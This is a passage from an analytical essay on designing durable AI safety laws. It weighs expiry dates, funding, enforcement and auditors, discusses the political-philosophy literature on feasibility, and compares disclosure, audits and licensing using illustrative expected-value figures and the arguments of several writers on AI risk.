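Congress could have protected the chip limits from exceptions by putting them in a statute from the start, but that would have given up the ability to adjust them. A post that Sacks endorsed made this objection to the AI Overwatch Act, claiming that it would weaken the president's bargaining position with China. A fixed technical limit also becomes outdated quickly. A chip that counts as advanced today may be ordinary in three years, and if Congress is slow to amend the law, companies will still need permission to export it.

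An expiry date guards against a rule becoming outdated, but it also means that a block at any veto point can end the rule. In the earlier example of seven veto points with an 80% chance of passing each, a permanent law has a 79% chance of surviving a repeal attempt, because its opponents have to win at every point. A law that expires has a 21% chance of surviving, because its supporters have to get a renewal through the same seven points. Patashnik advises putting short terms only on programmes that will quickly gain strong defenders, and making the others last at least ten years. The federal discussion draft of June 2026 went against this advice by ending its audit duties after three years. A legislature could instead order a review every few years and leave the rule in force unless it votes for a change.

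An early start date gives companies less time to undo a rule before they have invested in complying with it, but it also gives regulators less time to write workable standards. Europe's unfinished standards show that a start date can come too soon. A sponsor might start the cheap duties at once and the expensive ones later. Illinois has done roughly this, though until its audits begin in 2028, they will be exposed to the kind of pressure Colorado faced.

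**Dedicated funding** stops a legislature from withholding money from a rule it does not want to repeal, or from neglecting to fund it, as happened with the asteroid survey. When Congress enacted limits on American investment in Chinese technology in December 2025, it authorised $150 million to carry them out and set a deadline of 450 days, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026). An authorisation only permits Congress to provide the money later, so fees are a more reliable source. New York's new office will be funded by payments from developers, which do not depend on a yearly budget vote. However, the legislature gives up some control over spending, and an office that depends on five companies for its income may hesitate to drive one of them out of the state.

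**Enforcement by several bodies** protects a rule against one official who ignores it. If three enforcers each have an independent 50% chance of acting on a violation, there is about an 88% chance that at least one will. The advantage is smaller in practice because officials from the same party often make the same choice. Colorado chose a single enforcer and gave people no new right to sue. Having one enforcer is simpler for companies, which might otherwise settle with one and then face another who reads the law differently. It also makes a mistaken rule easier to soften, since only one office has to change its position.

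**Auditors with a stake in the rule** can provide the organised support that the public does not. Patashnik and Zelizer observe that laws with scattered benefits sometimes last because the firms that provide a service under them want to protect their "spoils". Once Illinois's auditors have hired staff and signed clients, they will have a reason to oppose a repeal bill at its hearing, even if nobody else does. They will have the same reason to oppose repeal if someone invents an automated test that does the job better for a tenth of the price. The Civil Aeronautics Board had similar support from the airlines it protected, and it lasted 40 years before Congress voted to close it.

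## Judging whether the version that can pass reduces the risk enough

A rule can last for decades without doing much good, so a sponsor also has to ask how much the version that can pass would reduce the risk. The sponsor should compare the final text, after amendments, with what companies would do without it. For example, the large developers published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so that requirement makes a difference only where companies would otherwise have dropped, weakened or ignored their frameworks.

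### What "infeasible" means

Opponents of a strict measure often call it infeasible, and so do supporters who would rather pursue something easier. The word can mean that a measure is impossible, or only that nobody is likely to try it. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, illustrate the difference with a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed instead of watching his daughter's hockey game. He could easily go, so his going is feasible but unlikely. Someone with no medical training who attempts a delicate brain operation will almost certainly fail however hard he tries. Brennan and Southwood therefore call an action feasible if a person who tried it would have a reasonable chance of succeeding.

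Gilabert and Lawford-Smith turned this idea into two tests in *Political Feasibility*, and Hamlin (2017) sets them out in *Feasibility Four Ways*. The first test is whether a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or physics, rules the outcome out. The second ranks outcomes by how probable they are if somebody tries to bring them about. Soft constraints, such as institutions and culture, lower that probability but can change.

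Few proposed AI rules conflict with a hard constraint. A law requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it might be an exception, if no test can yet provide that proof. Hamlin adds that actions may be feasible separately but not together. A coalition with money for one serious campaign might be able to pass an audit bill or a licensing bill, but not both.

Feasibility also depends on who is trying to pass the measure. In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith counts other people's unwillingness as a constraint on what someone can achieve, but not the person's own. An advocacy group should therefore treat reluctant senators as an obstacle, but when a senator won't support a bill because it is "not feasible", part of the obstacle is his own unwillingness to vote for it. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, separates predicting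 what people will do from blaming them for it. For example, campaigners against the death penalty may expect voters to care more about its cost than about human dignity, and can plan around this while still thinking the voters are wrong.

### How a forecast can defeat a measure

Southwood observes in *The feasibility issue* that people stop considering a proposal once they judge it infeasible. He thinks they often judge badly, because they confuse the infeasible with the unlikely or the wrong. They may also be judging a different proposal. For example, someone might call a carbon-neutral economy infeasible because he thinks it's infeasible to have one without higher petrol prices. Similarly, a legislator might dismiss licences for AI developers because he can't imagine a licensing system that never delays a product.

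Such judgments can reduce a bill's chances. Suppose ten organisations would each campaign for a licensing bill if they thought it had at least a 15% chance of passing, and that it would have a 20% chance if all ten campaigned. If a respected analyst tells them the chance is 5%, they all stay away, the sponsor gives up, and the bill fails. The analyst appears to have been right, but a forecast of 20% would have been right too, because the organisations would then have campaigned.

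Opponents therefore have a reason to call a bill hopeless whatever they privately believe. When the White House called Utah's HB 286 "unfixable", it was making a threat as well as an assessment. Carey warns that overly pessimistic predictions can lead people to settle for too little, and that the route they choose may prevent better outcomes later.

But optimism won't change the minds of 41 senators determined to filibuster, and organisations that trust an inflated forecast may waste money they could have spent on a bill with better prospects.

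### A simple test

A sponsor can compare measures by multiplying three numbers: the chance that a measure passes, the chance that it survives, and the share of the risk it would remove while in force. The figures below are invented.

| Measure | Chance of adoption | Chance of survival | Share of risk removed | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 80% | 90% | 2% | 1.44% |
| Audits | 40% | 70% | 10% | 2.8% |
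| Licensing with power to halt | 5% | 50% | 40% | 1% |
| The same licensing after a serious incident | 30% | 50% | 40% | 6% |

The last two columns are shares of the existing risk. If the chance of a catastrophe over ten years is 1%, for example, audits that remove a tenth of the risk would lower it to 0.9%.

In ordinary times, audits offer the largest expected reduction in risk, although disclosure is easier to pass and licensing would reduce risk more if adopted. Lawford-Smith points out that an unlikely outcome can still be worth pursuing if it would be good enough. Licensing would become a better option than audits if its chance of adoption rose above 14%.

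A serious incident could push licensing's chance of adoption well past that point, but it would probably help audits too. If the audits' chance of adoption doubled to 80%, their expected reduction in risk would be 5.6%, almost as much as licensing's. There may also be no incident while the sponsor waits. If the chance of one is one in five, licensing's average chance of adoption is 10% and its expected reduction is 2%, which is less than audits offer now.

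The third number is the hardest to estimate. If audits removed 5% of the risk instead of 10%, their expected reduction would be 1.4%, slightly below that of disclosure, and nobody can yet measure the difference between 5% and 10%. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing which assumption people disagree about than for choosing between measures with similar scores. It also counts a repealed rule as removing no risk, although a rule that lasts five years protects people during that time.

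### Costs and effects on later measures

The three numbers leave out what a rule costs society. Suppose, as before, that a disaster would cost each of 130 million households $300,000, or $39 trillion in total, and that its probability over ten years is 1%. Audits that remove 10% of the risk would be worth $39 billion and, at $5 million a year for each of five developers, would cost $250 million over the decade. Licensing that removes 40% of the risk would be worth $156 billion, so it would still be worth having if it cost the public $80 billion through delayed products, slower research and higher prices.

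If the probability of disaster is 0.1% instead, licensing is worth $15.6 billion and does far more harm than good, however easily it might pass. Audits are still worth $3.9 billion. Licensing breaks even at a probability of about 0.5%, and audits at about 0.006%. Two people can therefore agree about every clause of a bill but disagree about whether to pass it, because they disagree about the probability of disaster or the $80 billion cost of licensing.

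A rule might increase the risk, which would make the third number negative. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* illustrates several ways this could happen in short fictional scenes. In one, a safety researcher wants to investigate a new model's worrying abilities, but her manager makes her work on a minor flaw in face recognition because the regulator will not approve the model until she fixes it. In another, officials refuse computing power for a harmless safety experiment but approve requests from defence contractors, whose applications fit the forms. In a third, the United States bans most AI work, and research moves to countries that care less about safety.

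The scenes illustrate arguments about heavy regulation but are not evidence for them. No frontier developer in the United States needs a regulator's permission to use computing power, so SB 53 could not cause the refusal in the second scene. Lighter rules could still misdirect effort, because an audit that checks for outdated dangers may occupy the people best able to find new ones.

Passing one measure can also change the chance of adopting the next. If a disclosure law raises the chance of adopting audits from 40% to 50%, this adds 0.56 percentage points to disclosure's own 1.44%, for a total of 2%. If the law instead lowers that chance to 30%, the total falls to 0.88%. If the law lowers the chance below about 14%, the sponsor would have done better not to pursue disclosure.

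### Whether disclosure and audits reduce risk

There is very little evidence on whether the new laws have changed what frontier developers do. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026. New York's law has yet to take effect, and Illinois's audits have yet to start. In early December 2026 there seemed to be no published study of whether SB 53 or the EU duties had made any model safer.

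The breach of Hugging Face happened about six months after SB 53 took effect. It shows that publishing a framework is not enough to prevent failures, though one case cannot show whether such a law makes them rarer. If a court accepts California's claim that OpenAI left most of its loss-of-control incidents out of its public reports, that would suggest that disclosure is incomplete. Even then, SB 53's narrow definition of an incident may not have covered the omitted ones.

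Researchers could learn more by counting the promises in each company's framework, before and after the law, that are specific enough for an attorney general to enforce. If the promises have become vaguer, the duty to keep them may be the reason.

An older AI rule gives some reason for doubt. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission yearly bias audits and publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken it.

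Disclosure has worked better elsewhere. In *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), Bennear and Olmstead studied a US rule that made large water suppliers mail their customers a yearly report on contamination. They estimated that the rule cut Massachusetts suppliers' violations by 30% to 44%. But those suppliers also had to meet numerical limits on contamination, whereas SB 53 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The customers also had a reason to read the reports, because they drank the water, while few members of the public will read a developer's framework.

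The best evidence on audits comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

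Developers in Illinois will choose and pay their auditors, much as the factories did, so the assumed 10% reduction may be too high for these audits. Pollution is also easier to measure than the chance that a model will cause a disaster, so even an independent auditor could miss the most important danger.

Economic theory offers some support for minimum safety standards. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. The provider's safety work benefits all of them, but the provider cannot recover the full benefit through its fees, so it may invest too little in safety. A compulsory minimum raises this investment, though a strict one reduces profits and may drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy notes that in a similar model by Laufer and colleagues, weak regulation can reduce safety.

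Tsoy's model covers everyday failures, such as bad advice from a chatbot, and excludes catastrophic risk. It also assumes a standard that sets a minimum level of safety, whereas SB 53 mainly requires developers to follow standards they write themselves. Tsoy's result therefore does not show that SB 53 will increase developers' spending on safety.

### Small steps, a halt or no new rules

Senator Scott Wiener took the achievable step when he followed SB 1047 with the lighter SB 53. Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, describes a similar choice facing strikers, who could demand a 20% raise with little chance of success or a 10% raise with a very good chance. He thinks desperately poor strikers have more reason to ask for 10%, while comfortable ones can more easily risk asking for 20%. By this reasoning, people who think the danger is close should take whatever protection they can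 get soon.

The comparison works only if partial protection is worth something, as half a raise is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thinks partial protection is worth almost nothing. In 2023 he declined to sign an open letter because he thought its request, a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, was too little. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that governments should agree to halt its development worldwide.

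If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, confirming that a developer followed its framework achieves very little, because the developer can still build the lethal system. If audits remove 0.1% of the risk instead of 10%, their expected reduction falls to 0.028%. Licensing's expected reduction is 1%, about 36 times as large, even with only a 5% chance of passing. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore accept Wiener's estimate of the politics and still reject his strategy. Their own proposal is harder to pass than national licensing because rival governments would have to agree to it.

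In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares also argues that advocates should state their fears plainly instead of softening them to seem reasonable. An expert who believes AI may kill everyone but asks only for a yearly report gives legislators a reason to think the danger is small. But a legislator who has heard only a demand for a worldwide halt may conclude that there is nothing useful he can do.

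Both sides can cite California's experience. Illinois built its audit law on Wiener's lighter bill, but SB 1047's shutdown requirement also reappeared in the proposals of Newsom's own experts. The failed bill may have helped make that idea familiar.

Gilabert warns against naive idealism, which ignores poor odds, and against conservative realism, which treats obstacles as fixed when people could remove them. He would judge a small step partly by whether it expands what people can do next. By that standard, New York's new office may matter more than the reports it will receive, because it can write further regulations.

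Others oppose even modest rules. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths from disease, accidents and other causes that AI could have prevented. If he is right about the benefits and the risk of catastrophe is negligible, even cheap audits are a waste. His argument is much stronger against a long halt than against an audit that delays nothing. He has invested in AI companies, but that has no bearing on whether slowing AI would lead to deaths.

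The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a more moderate view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. They worry that restricting powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure, and they prefer to strengthen society's defences against misuse. They also support collecting better evidence about risks, so their argument is much stronger against licensing than against incident reports. They and Yudkowsky and Soares again disagree about the danger itself. Governments can correct a weak law later if AI develops slowly, but they may not get the chance if it advances very quickly.

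### Planning for little political will

Some AI safety researchers think their colleagues spend too much time on methods that only a very cautious developer would use. A company's staff may hesitate to say how little delay their employer would accept, because the answer would make the company look reckless. Outside advocates may also avoid the subject because they fear lowering expectations or hope that a large demand will make a smaller one seem reasonable. Researchers could therefore develop excellent safeguards that nobody adopts and give too little attention to less burdensome ones.

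Suppose one method burdens developers little and removes 3% of the risk, and they will certainly use it. A second method removes 30% but delays each model by six months. If there is a 10% chance that developers will accept the delay, or that governments will impose it, the two methods are equally valuable. If the chance is lower, the first method is better.

There is still good reason to keep some people working on expensive methods, because political will can change faster than research can. An expensive method may take years to develop, and officials who suddenly want one after a disaster will have to choose from what already exists, as Congress did with Kefauver's drug bill in 1962. Researchers who work only on what companies will accept today also help make the low estimate of political will come true. But this doesn't mean that anyone will use the expensive methods. OpenAI's pause of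 at most 11 days is weak evidence about whether a developer would accept a delay of six months.
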